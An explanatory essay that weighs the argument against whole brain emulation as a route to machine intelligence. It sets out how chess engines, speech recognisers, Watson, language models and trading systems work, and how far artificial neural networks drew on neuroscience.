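# Is brain scanning a credible route to machine intelligence when other methods are already working?

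## What is the argument against brain scanning, and what would it have to show?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to make an intelligent machine by copying a brain. Its advocates would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the images into a working model of the cells and their connections, and run the model on a computer. A good enough copy would behave as the original brain would have, with the memories and skills that brain had when it was scanned.

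The alternative to brain scanning is engineered AI, which here means any intelligent system that people build without scanning and copying a brain. Some engineered AI is narrow, such as a chess or transcription program, which performs one kind of task. General AI would do most of the intellectual work that people do, though writers define it differently. Artificial neural networks also count as engineered AI, despite their name. They are programs made of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections come from training on data rather than from scanning a brain.

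Nobody has emulated a human brain, while engineered AI is in daily use all over the world. One argument against brain scanning is that practical engineers ignored it and got good results by other means, so it must have poor prospects. The argument is intuitively appealing, but it conflates several claims, and "poor prospects" could mean more than one thing.

### From tissue to program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scanning procedure, which destroys the brain. After the animal's death, technicians preserve the brain chemically and cut it into sections, often tens of nanometres thick. They image the sections, typically with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People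 then correct the software's mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

A connectome cannot be run on its own. It shows which neurons connect to which, but electron microscopy captures very little of the chemistry (the neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels) that determines how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. Modellers therefore have to supply a neuron model, the equations that describe how a neuron responds to its inputs, for each neuron. The simplest models add up the inputs and fire at a threshold, while the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe the behaviour of the ion channels. Modellers also need rules for plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons that underlie learning and memory, because an emulation without it could not learn anything new.

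The missing numbers come largely from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues put a stage before the scan, in which researchers record the activity of neurons while the animal perceives and acts. The modellers tune their equations until the model's activity matches the recordings, then test the result on recordings they held back. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* divides the work the same way, into recording the activity, reconstructing the wiring, and modelling the brain from both. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* instead divides it into scanning and "functionalization", which is roughly the job of getting from a scanned structure to one that works, and treats the two as largely independent problems. If that is right, a superb microscope could leave the modelling problem about as hard as before.

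To run the model, researchers also have to connect it to a simulated or robotic body, because a brain without senses or muscles does nothing that anyone can observe. They feed the model sights and sounds, translate its activity into movement, and can then compare its behaviour with the animal's.

### What counts as an emulation

A program can behave like a person without being an emulation of one. Zanichelli and colleagues borrow the distinction between simulation and emulation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a technical roadmap for the field in 2008. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it imitates. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

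Their illustration is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

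In practice the difference is one of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including wiring, cell types, plasticity and timing. The wiring scale runs from random connections to a complete connectome with verified synapses, and the plasticity scale from a frozen network to one that grows and prunes its own connections. They set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation, but add that reaching it does not make the emulation accurate. They define "whole brain" as at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

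AI that borrows only an idea or two from neuroscience is even further from brain scanning. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if designers copy only a few key insights about brains, the resulting AI might be very unlike a human. Such a system counts here as engineered AI because its designers didn't scan a brain. An opponent of brain scanning can therefore accept that engineers learned from the brain without abandoning the argument.

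### Tyler's essay

Tim Tyler makes an early and full case against brain scanning in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, the script of a video talk. The script is undated, but Tyler cites the 2008 roadmap, so it must be from 2008 or later. He argues against the claim that somebody will scan an individual human brain and "boot it up in cyberspace" before other routes to intelligent machines become viable. He calls this an extreme position, but he does not object to people looking to the brain for clues.

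Tyler's main argument is that duplicating the brain's functions in another medium would take an enormous effort, because natural selection cobbled the brain together and it is about as hard to maintain as anything else that evolved. He says engineers will build intelligent machines in other ways well before such duplication is feasible, and that few people will then care about a copy of the brain.

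Tyler considers the advantages of emulation, including that an emulation arrives already educated. He replies that training is slow only for robots that must learn in the physical world. A machine can often learn at high speed when its training data are on the internet or in a virtual world. This was a good judgment, as large language models now learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

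Advocates also claim that someone could copy a brain without understanding how it is organised. The economist Robin Hanson compares emulating a brain to running old software on a new computer with an emulator, a program that imitates the old processor. Tyler thinks the comparison is misleading. People write emulators when the emulator is simple and the software is complicated. He argues that most of a brain's complexity is in its fine structure and in the environment that shaped it, and that the program can't be cleanly separated from the machine that runs it. If he is right, writing the emulator is the hard part of copying a brain.

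Tyler also argues that engineers don't generally build things by scanning their natural counterparts. The usual example is that aeroplanes weren't made by scanning birds, and he adds that water filters aren't scanned kidneys and the Hoover Dam isn't a scanned beaver dam. He thinks it would be strange if machine intelligence turned out to be the exception. He also says that the organisations best placed to pay for intelligent machines want something much bigger than one human-sized mind.

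The rest of the essay is mostly about whether anyone would want an emulation. Tyler asks who would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to move to Australia and star on television. The essay also argues that copies of human minds would be unsafe, because human minds lose their tempers and have breakdowns, and that the public would refuse them equal rights. At the end, Tyler suspects that the whole idea is primarily a public relations exercise, and mentions IBM and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These points carry much less weight than the ones about difficulty, because an emulation could be feasible even if it were unwelcome, and IBM's desire for publicity doesn't affect whether a microscope can image a cortex.

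In an online exchange after the essay appeared, Tyler put the engineering point more bluntly. The world already holds a mountain of machine intelligence, he said, and none of it came from scanning. He also said that he was more than 90 per cent confident that engineered AI would come before emulation, and explained how he got there. He had not tried to estimate how long each route would take. He had looked at other feats of engineering, seen that design almost always beats wholesale scanning, and expected the same again. (He allowed some exceptions: people do scan pictures and sound.)

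One of Tyler's critics replied that an abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge, but that doesn't mean the abacus came first. This is a good reply because engineered AI may well be easier to build once somebody knows what to build, but finding that out is part of the work. Advocates of emulation think scanning would let them skip that part. Tyler's essay doesn't compare the difficulty of scanning a brain with the difficulty of understanding intelligence well enough to design it. He appeals to other feats of engineering to make the comparison unnecessary, which works only if intelligence resembles flight and water filtration in the relevant ways.

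### The argument in steps

Tyler's remark about the mountain of existing machine intelligence is close to the argument from practical engineering. A fuller version includes specific kinds of working system, such as the four below, which are not Tyler's examples but fit his argument.

1. Engineers have built systems that play games, recognise speech, trade on financial markets and answer questions.
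2. Those systems owe nothing to brain scanning.
3. Engineers choose their methods by how promising the methods are, so their neglect of scanning is evidence against it.
4. Success at separate tasks leads on to general AI.
5. Therefore, brain scanning has dim prospects as a route to machine intelligence.

The argument is that these systems owe nothing to scanning. It does not need the stronger claim that they owe nothing to the study of brains, and Tyler, who is happy for engineers to take clues from the brain, does not make that claim.

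If these systems exist and none of them came from a scan, then a machine can play chess or transcribe speech without a copied brain. That doesn't show whether copying a brain would work, just as the success of petrol cars in 1920 didn't prove that battery cars could never be any good. To conclude that brain scanning isn't a credible route to machine intelligence, a defender of the argument has to add either the claim about engineers' judgement or the claim about general AI, and the two lead to quite different arguments.

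The argument treats engineers' neglect of brain scanning as an expert judgement against it, which carries some weight if the engineers considered the question. A programmer who wanted to beat a chess champion in the 1990s had no scanned human brain to try, and would have had little use for one. Choosing search algorithms was sensible then, but it was hardly a judgement about what scanning might achieve decades later.

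The argument is more promising when it includes the claim about general AI. In that version, each success at a separate task brings engineered AI closer to general AI, while emulation has barely begun. But this lead doesn't show that engineered AI will get there first, because that depends on how much work each approach has left. The numbered steps don't cover how long emulation would take, so the argument is missing the premise that scanning and emulating a human brain will take longer than the remaining work on general AI. Tyler believes this because he expects emulation to take an "enormous" effort, but he gives no figures.

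### Three conclusions

"Dim prospects" might mean that emulation is impossible, that it will not be the first route to machine intelligence, or that it is not worth paying for. Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another.

The success of other methods is no evidence that emulation is impossible. Showing that would require an argument about the nature of brains or minds. An essay in The New Atlantis makes such an argument by disputing the premise that the mind is a computer with a program that could in theory be described completely. This objection doesn't obviously apply to emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it. They ask for a copy of the brain's causal dynamics and leave questions of consciousness aside, so a modeller could meet their standard without finding "the mind's program". The modeller would still have to assume that a computer can reproduce those dynamics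 closely enough, and a critic could dispute that. Tyler is scornful of emulation, but he implies that it is possible, because he predicts it will arrive long after engineered AI.

Tyler's main thesis is that emulation will not come first, and the success of engineered AI is clearly relevant to it. How relevant depends on what counts as machine intelligence. If a chess program counts, engineered AI got there first decades ago. But advocates of emulation mean something closer to general AI, so the four kinds of system are evidence against their view only to the extent that they are steps towards general AI.

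Tyler also holds that emulation is not worth funding. In the online exchange he compared it to throwing money down the drain, because he thought emulation would come too late even with more money. This follows if the money is meant to produce the first intelligent machine, but Zanichelli and colleagues report other purposes. Many scientists want a faithful model in order to understand perception and memory, and clinicians want a quick way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. Neither purpose requires emulation to arrive before other forms of machine intelligence. Others hope that an AI with an architecture like the brain's would be easier to align with human values, and for them timing may matter a great deal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses a similar hope, that emulations could reduce the risks of the initial transition to general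 AI. An emulation that arrives after the transition can't help with that.

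## How do chess programs, speech recognisers, question-answering systems and trading systems work?

The argument from practical engineering starts with systems that already work, but Tyler doesn't explain how they work. Most have also changed a great deal since he wrote. Experts wrote much of the knowledge into the older versions by hand, and computers supplied the speed. Newer versions get more of their knowledge from training on data, which uses much of the computing power.

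### Chess by search

A traditional chess program has two main parts. An evaluation function gives a position a score, and a search looks ahead through possible moves to find positions worth scoring. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a typical evaluation function. Experts choose the features that matter, such as the pieces on the board, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. The program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

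score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

If a pawn counts for 1 and a knight for 3, White is one point ahead when White has an extra knight and Black has two extra pawns. The program might subtract half a point if White's king is exposed. The sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, the position looks good for White until Black takes the queen. The program therefore plays out any pending captures before it scores the position.

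The search assumes that each player will choose the best move available. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are in pawns, from White's point of view:

- White plays A
  - Black replies A1: +2
  - Black replies A2: +4
- White plays B
  - Black replies B1: −1
  - Black replies B2: not examined

Black would answer A with A1, so A is worth +2 to White. Once the program has scored B1, the score shows that Black can hold White to −1 after B. Black can play B1 whatever B2 leads to, so White should choose A, and the program skips B2 and every position that follows from it. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without making the chosen move any worse. Alpha is the best score that White has already secured elsewhere in the search, and beta is the equivalent limit for Black.

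How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 36 legal moves in every position, a full search two moves deep for each side reaches about 1.7 million final positions. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would need to examine only about 2,600 of them. The best move isn't known in advance, but a quick, shallow search gives a good idea of which moves to try first in a deeper one.

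IBM's Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 480 custom-made chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In three minutes it could search every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately, and it followed the most forcing lines further. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

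Deep Blue's strength came from how it evaluated positions as well as how fast it searched them. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, although it searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. They created and weighted most of these by hand, and added some after test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the rematch, gave a rook partial credit for standing behind a pawn that might soon capture something and open up the file. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the two matches how much of the improvement came from better evaluation and how much from speed.

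Deep Blue learned very little from data. The team used a statistical tool to raise the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, which it had set too low. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games also nudged the program towards popular opening moves, but grandmasters prepared the main opening book by hand.

### Chess by self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, uses an artificial neural network instead of a handcrafted evaluation function. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player will lose, draw or win. The designers gave it the rules and a network layout that suits a grid of squares, but didn't program in the fact that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

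AlphaZero also replaces alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search. The program runs hundreds of simulations from the current position. At each step it favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the running average for every move along the path. The program soon stops simulating bad moves, and it plays the move it tried most.

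At the start of training the network's numbers are random. The program plays games against itself, and the training then adjusts the network to reduce an error, which Silver and colleagues define as follows:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's predicted result, v, with the actual result, z. The second compares p(a), the network's probability for each move a, with π(a), the share of the search that went to that move. The last term penalises large values of θ, the network's parameters, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

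Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 0.1 and values the position at 0. The search then spends 60 per cent of its simulations on the sacrifice, and the player goes on to win. Training pushes the probability towards 0.6 and the value towards +1. The search plays better than the network does alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

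AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. The games were generated on 5,000 specialised chips, and one chip would have needed about five years. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses for AlphaZero.

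In that match AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero was far more selective, but the difference in positions searched doesn't measure the difference in computing power. Each pass through AlphaZero's network takes much more arithmetic than calculating a handcrafted score, and AlphaZero ran on chips suited to that arithmetic.

The same training method also worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi, with separate training for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

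Stockfish's developers learned from AlphaZero but kept their existing alpha-beta search. In August 2020 they added a network, much smaller than AlphaZero's, to score positions within that search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the scores that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. The network learns to estimate immediately the score that a search would take longer to compute.

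A network is usually slower to compute than a simple sum, and an alpha-beta program has millions of positions to score. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) explains how Stockfish's design keeps its network fast. A move changes very little on the board, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. If a knight goes from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the numbers for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3. This works well because the updates happen in the input layer, which contains nearly all of the network's parameters. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) counts 10.5 million parameters there and 17,500 in the other layers.

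In a test of 60,000 games, the version of Stockfish with the network scored 63 per cent against the version with handcrafted evaluation. The developers kept both kinds of evaluation for a while, then removed the handcrafted one in Stockfish 16.1. They trained the network for the latest release, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions. These had been scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as an open-source descendant of AlphaZero. So Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, now bases much of its evaluation on scores from a program that learned by self-play.

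People still build much of Stockfish by hand. They write the rules that determine which lines to search more deeply, and they choose the network's inputs, such as which pieces are under threat. Computing power has also grown, and on the best hardware Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average in 1997. It beats any human even on an old computer.

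*PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish at 2,747 and Stockfish 18 at 3,692, and predicts that the original would win none of 100 games against the newer version. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* reports that the first release with a neural network gained roughly 130 points over the one before. That was a large gain for one release, but most of the improvement came from years of smaller changes.

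### Speech recognition

Speech has no rulebook for a program to search. The same word sounds different from one speaker to the next, and people run their words together. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere began to treat recognition as a problem in probability. They wanted the words that were most probable given the recording. By Bayes' rule, these are the words that maximise

P(sound | words) × P(words)

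P(sound | words) is the probability of hearing that sound if somebody said those words, and P(words) is the probability that somebody would say them.

An old joke in the field is that "recognise speech" sounds like "wreck a nice beach". With invented numbers, a recogniser might compare the two like this:

| Candidate | P(sound \| words) | P(words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
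| wreck a nice beach | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 |

The beach fits the sound slightly better, but "recognise speech" wins by a factor of about 33 because people say it much more often.

Recognisers used a hidden Markov model to estimate P(sound | words). The model treats each speech sound as a short chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. The software cuts the recording into slices about a hundredth of a second apart. At each slice the model either stays in its current state or moves on to the next, and each state makes some sounds more likely than others. When someone speaks slowly, the model stays in each state for longer. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sounds, so the software has to work out which sequence of states best explains them.

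P(words) came from counting. The researchers took a large body of text and counted how often each word followed the two words before it.

Experts supplied a list of speech sounds, a pronunciation dictionary and a method of summarising each slice of the recording. The probabilities came from transcribed speech and ordinary text, so even the early recognisers learned much more from data than Deep Blue did. Faster computers let recognisers consider larger vocabularies and more candidate sentences.

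Around 2012 speech recognition moved to deep neural networks, which have many layers of units. At first the networks took over only one job inside the hidden Markov model, judging how well each slice of sound matched each state. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from four research groups. The groups measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On one test of telephone conversations, the networks cut the error rate from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent with the same 309 hours of training speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. This is good evidence that the gain came from the networks and not just from more data.

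Later systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single model converts sound to text. An encoder turns the recording into a series of numerical summaries, and a decoder turns the summaries into words. In one popular method, the network outputs a letter or a blank for each slice of the recording, and the software merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so "c, c, blank, a, a, t" becomes "cat". During training, the method adds up the probabilities of all the ways the letters could line up with the sound. Nobody has to mark where each sound begins or write a pronouncing dictionary.

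*Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of speech recognisers, listed 86 models in March 2026. In some of them, the decoder is a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so it can already predict which words are likely. That doesn't guarantee a better recogniser. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) tried four language models as decoders, and the best still made more errors than Whisper, an OpenAI model trained on a very large collection of audio from the web.

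Nvidia released one of the more accurate combinations, Canary-Qwen-2.5B, in July 2025. Its word error rate averaged 5.63 per cent across the leaderboard's English tests, ranging from 1.6 per cent on clearly read audiobooks to about 10 per cent on recorded meetings. *Position* (2026) says that the leaderboard's creators designed it partly because short English recordings no longer separated the best models.

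### Question answering

IBM's Watson won a televised match of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, against two of the show's most successful players. Ferrucci and colleagues had described its design in *Building Watson* (2010). For each clue, Watson went through four stages:

1. It analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it needed, such as a city or a president.
2. It searched a stored library of documents and drew up a list of candidate answers, often several hundred of them.
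3. It looked for evidence about each promising candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence. One might check whether the dates fitted, and another whether the candidate was the right kind of thing.
4. It combined the scores into a confidence for each candidate, and pressed the buzzer only if the best one was high enough.

The last stage used weights that Watson had learned from old clues with known answers. As a realistic example with invented numbers, suppose every candidate answer starts at −3, gains 2 if it is the right kind of thing, and gains 1.5 if it has a closely matching passage. A candidate with both kinds of evidence totals 0.5, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−total) turns into a confidence of 62 per cent. A candidate with only the matching passage totals −1.5, which gives 18 per cent.

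Watson's most famous mistake shows how it weighted evidence. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto" to a clue about Chicago's airports. IBM's researchers explained that Watson had learned to give category titles little weight, because the answers in *Jeopardy!* often stray from them. Watson's confidence in the answer was low, but contestants have to answer in that round.

Watson depended on all three ingredients. A team of about 20 researchers spent years on the scoring programs, the weights came from old clues, and the hardware made the system fast enough to use. Watson needed about two hours to answer a clue on a single processor, but only three to five seconds on more than 2,500 processor cores working in parallel.

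Most question-answering systems today use a large language model, an artificial neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it on real text by hiding what comes next. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.51. At 0.9, it would be 0.11. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters to reduce the error over an enormous amount of text.

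To answer a question, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model learns facts without being given a list of them, because a fact such as the name of France's capital helps it to predict sentences about France.

The early speech recognisers also calculated P(words) by predicting the next word, but they used only the two words before it. Modern models can use many thousands. Most rely on the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that calculates, for each token, how much weight to give every token before it.

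*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model answered 71 per cent of the questions in a trivia test after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without consulting any documents or being trained for that test. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor and much the same design, so much of the improvement came from more computing power and more text.

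Language models still need plenty of human work. Developers choose and filter the training text, pay people to write good answers and rank the model's answers, then train the model further on the results. But nobody writes 50 programs to weigh the evidence for an answer. The lack of such programs is also a weakness, because the model can produce a fluent answer that no evidence supports. Many systems now search for relevant documents before they answer, as Watson did.

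### Trading

Trading systems are harder to assess because the most successful firms publish very little, though the basic strategies are public. Tyler says hedge fund managers are likely to fund intelligent machines, but their choices are useful evidence only if outsiders know what they built.

Some trading systems do market making, in which a firm offers to buy and sell the same share all day. It might offer to buy at $99.98 and sell at $100.02, making four cents when it does both. It loses money to traders who know more than it does, such as those who buy at $100.02 because they know good news is about to take the share to $101. The firm's software has to predict small price movements and change its offers quickly, before other traders can take advantage of the old ones.

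Another is statistical arbitrage, in which software looks for prices that have moved away from their usual relationship. Suppose the shares of two soft-drink companies, A and B, rarely trade more than $2 apart. Today A is at $52 and B is at $49. The program borrows 100 shares of A and sells them for $5,200, and buys 100 shares of B for $4,900. A week later A is at $50.50 and B is at $50. The program makes $150 by buying back A for $5,050 and $100 by selling B for $5,000, a total profit of $250 before costs.

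If both shares had fallen by $3 instead, the profit on A would have cancelled the loss on B. The result depends on the gap between the two prices, not on whether the market rises or falls. The trade goes wrong when the gap has a good reason to exist. If somebody makes a takeover bid for A and the gap widens to $6, the program loses $300.

*Pairs Trading* (Gatev, Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst, 2006) tested a trading rule on American shares from 1962 to 2002. The rule paired shares that had moved together over the past year and traded them for the next six months whenever the gap between their prices became unusually wide. It earned excess returns of up to 11 per cent a year and could have run on an ordinary computer. The researchers wrote the rule, and the data determined only the pairs and what counted as a wide gap.

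Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, is the best-known link between trading and the other systems. One of Simons's early partners, Leonard Baum, had helped develop the standard method for training hidden Markov models. In 1993 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer left IBM's speech-recognition group to join Renaissance, which they later ran together. The move made sense because speech recognition and trading both involve finding faint patterns in a lot of noisy data. These connections don't show that Renaissance uses hidden Markov models to trade.

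Gregory Zuckerman's book about the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), quotes Mercer as saying that it was right 50.75 per cent of the time. That small edge adds up over many trades. If each trade were an independent bet that won or lost one dollar, a trader with Mercer's edge would be $150 ahead on average after 10,000 bets, with a typical swing of $100 either way, and could still be losing. After a million bets, the average gain would be $15,000 and the typical swing only $1,000. Real trades are not independent and they have costs, but the benefit of repeating a small edge is why such firms want computers that can make a great many trades.

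Zuckerman reports that Renaissance's Medallion fund returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Luck is a very poor explanation for a record that long. But we can't tell from the returns how much of the profit came from learned models and how much from clean data, low trading costs or borrowed money.

Recent evidence about machine learning in trading is patchy. Jane Street, a large trading firm, ran a public forecasting competition that finished in 2025. It gave contestants real market data without the variables' names, so they could show that a model made successful predictions but couldn't tell what it was predicting. Man Group, a London investment firm, said in 2025 that a system built on language models was proposing trading strategies to its researchers. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that funds at High-Flyer, the Chinese firm whose founder also started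 the AI company DeepSeek, gained an average of about 57 per cent in 2025. High-Flyer uses machine learning heavily, but Chinese shares also rose that year.

Academic work is easier to check, and it gives some reason for caution. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that models with thousands of parameters could time the American stock market better than simple ones, even when trained on only 12 months of data at a time. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found that with so little data, the complex model was in effect averaging recent returns and betting that the trend would continue. That strategy had worked in the period studied, but the model hadn't learned it from the data.

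Secrecy makes this kind of check impossible for the firms themselves. They have good reason to keep a successful trading method secret, because it loses its value when competitors copy it, and they have nothing to gain from publicising the losses of a bad one.

The funds that people hear about are also the ones that survived, because failed funds close and drop out of the comparison. If 1,000 funds traded by tossing coins, about one would probably beat the market ten years in a row, and journalists would mistake its luck for skill. Even within Renaissance, success has been uneven. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76 per cent, while the firm's largest fund for outside investors lost about 19 per cent.

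## How much did these systems take from the brain, and is flight the right comparison?

As far as anyone outside the trading firms can tell, none of the systems in the argument from practical engineering came from a brain scan, so the argument's premise about scanning holds. The stronger claim people sometimes make, that engineers succeeded by ignoring the brain altogether, is true of only some of these systems.

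### From no debt to a full copy

A designer can take very little from the brain or a great deal:

| Debt to the brain | What the designer takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Alpha-beta search in chess |
| Borrowed ideas | A general principle, such as units that add up their inputs | Artificial neural networks |
| Measured detail | Data from an actual nervous system, such as its wiring | Fruit fly models that use a connectome |
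| Full copy | All the components and causal dynamics, at a chosen level of detail | Whole brain emulation |

Alpha-beta search follows from the logic of two-player games and doesn't depend on any knowledge of the brain. Deep Blue's designers drew on what grandmasters knew about chess, but not on how their brains worked.

Early speech recognition didn't draw on the brain either. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) describes how Frederick Jelinek came to lead IBM's speech group in 1972. His field was information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and only four members of the original group knew anything about speech. The group treated the speaker's words as a message that had arrived garbled. When they needed a model of English, a linguist offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. They used word counts instead, which were a computer designer's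 idea.

The brain's influence on artificial neural networks, by contrast, is fairly easy to trace. AlphaZero, current speech recognisers and large language models all use these networks.

### Neurons as arithmetic

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a simple logical device. It either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are firing and none of its inhibitory inputs is. With two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two, the unit computes "and", because it fires only when both inputs do. With a threshold of one it computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units could compute any logical expression. (John von Neumann used their notation in his 1945 design for a stored-program computer, so even the machines that run alpha-beta search have a faint connection with the neuron.)

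These units couldn't learn. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which gives each input an adjustable weight:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > threshold, and 0 otherwise

After each example, the perceptron adjusts its weights:

new weight = old weight + rate × (correct output − actual output) × input

Suppose both inputs are 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The sum is 0.5, so the unit doesn't fire. If it should have fired, and the learning rate is 0.1, both weights go up by 0.1. The sum is then 0.7, and the unit fires.

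A single perceptron can't learn "one or the other, but not both". It must not fire when both inputs are off, so its threshold can't be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone has to make it fire. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so it wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits like this in 1969. Several layers of units can solve the problem, but Rosenblatt's rule provides no way to train the middle layers.

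Modern networks still use weighted sums. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) explains that the "activation function", which turns the sum into an output, originally stood for a neuron's firing rate. Researchers in the 1950s thought the rate carried most of the signal. Neuroscientists have since found that the timing of individual spikes can matter too, but engineers kept the simpler version because it worked. They also let units produce negative outputs, which helps with training, although a real firing rate can't be negative.

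### Cats, digits and chessboards

The next big idea taken from the brain came from research on vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them spots and bars of light. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded best to a particular angle, but kept responding when the edge shifted position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

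Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a program for recognising handwritten characters, which he published in 1980. One layer repeated the same small detector at every position in the image. Each unit in the next layer responded if any detector in its neighbourhood did. Fukushima stacked several pairs of these layers, so that later pairs responded to larger and more complicated shapes, wherever those shapes appeared in the image.

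A one-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, and a detector subtracts each pixel from the one on its right. The detector produces 0, 0, 7, 0, and the 7 marks the edge. The next layer keeps the larger number from each pair, which gives 0, 7. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 and the detector produces 0, 0, 0, 7, but the next layer still gives 0, 7.

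Sliding one detector across an image is called convolution. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes, and networks of this kind later dominated computer vision. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) also credits the brain with both convolution and the pooling step that keeps the larger number. AlphaZero, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a network that slides small detectors across the board, so its design draws partly on experiments on cats.

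However, convolutional networks copy the cortex only loosely. Every copy of a detector in the network uses the same weights, so what it learns from one part of the image applies everywhere. Each neuron in a cat's cortex has its own synapses, and changing them doesn't automatically change its neighbours'.

### Reward and dopamine

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. One important method, temporal-difference learning, compares successive predictions of future reward:

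δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the program's estimate of the reward from a given situation onwards, r is the reward it has just received, and γ discounts later rewards. δ is the prediction error. If it is positive, things have turned out better than predicted, and the program raises V(now).

Suppose an animal hears a bell and then gets a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first it expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After many repetitions, it expects the juice as soon as it hears the bell. The bell itself is still a surprise, so the error of +1 now comes at the bell, and the expected juice produces no error. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

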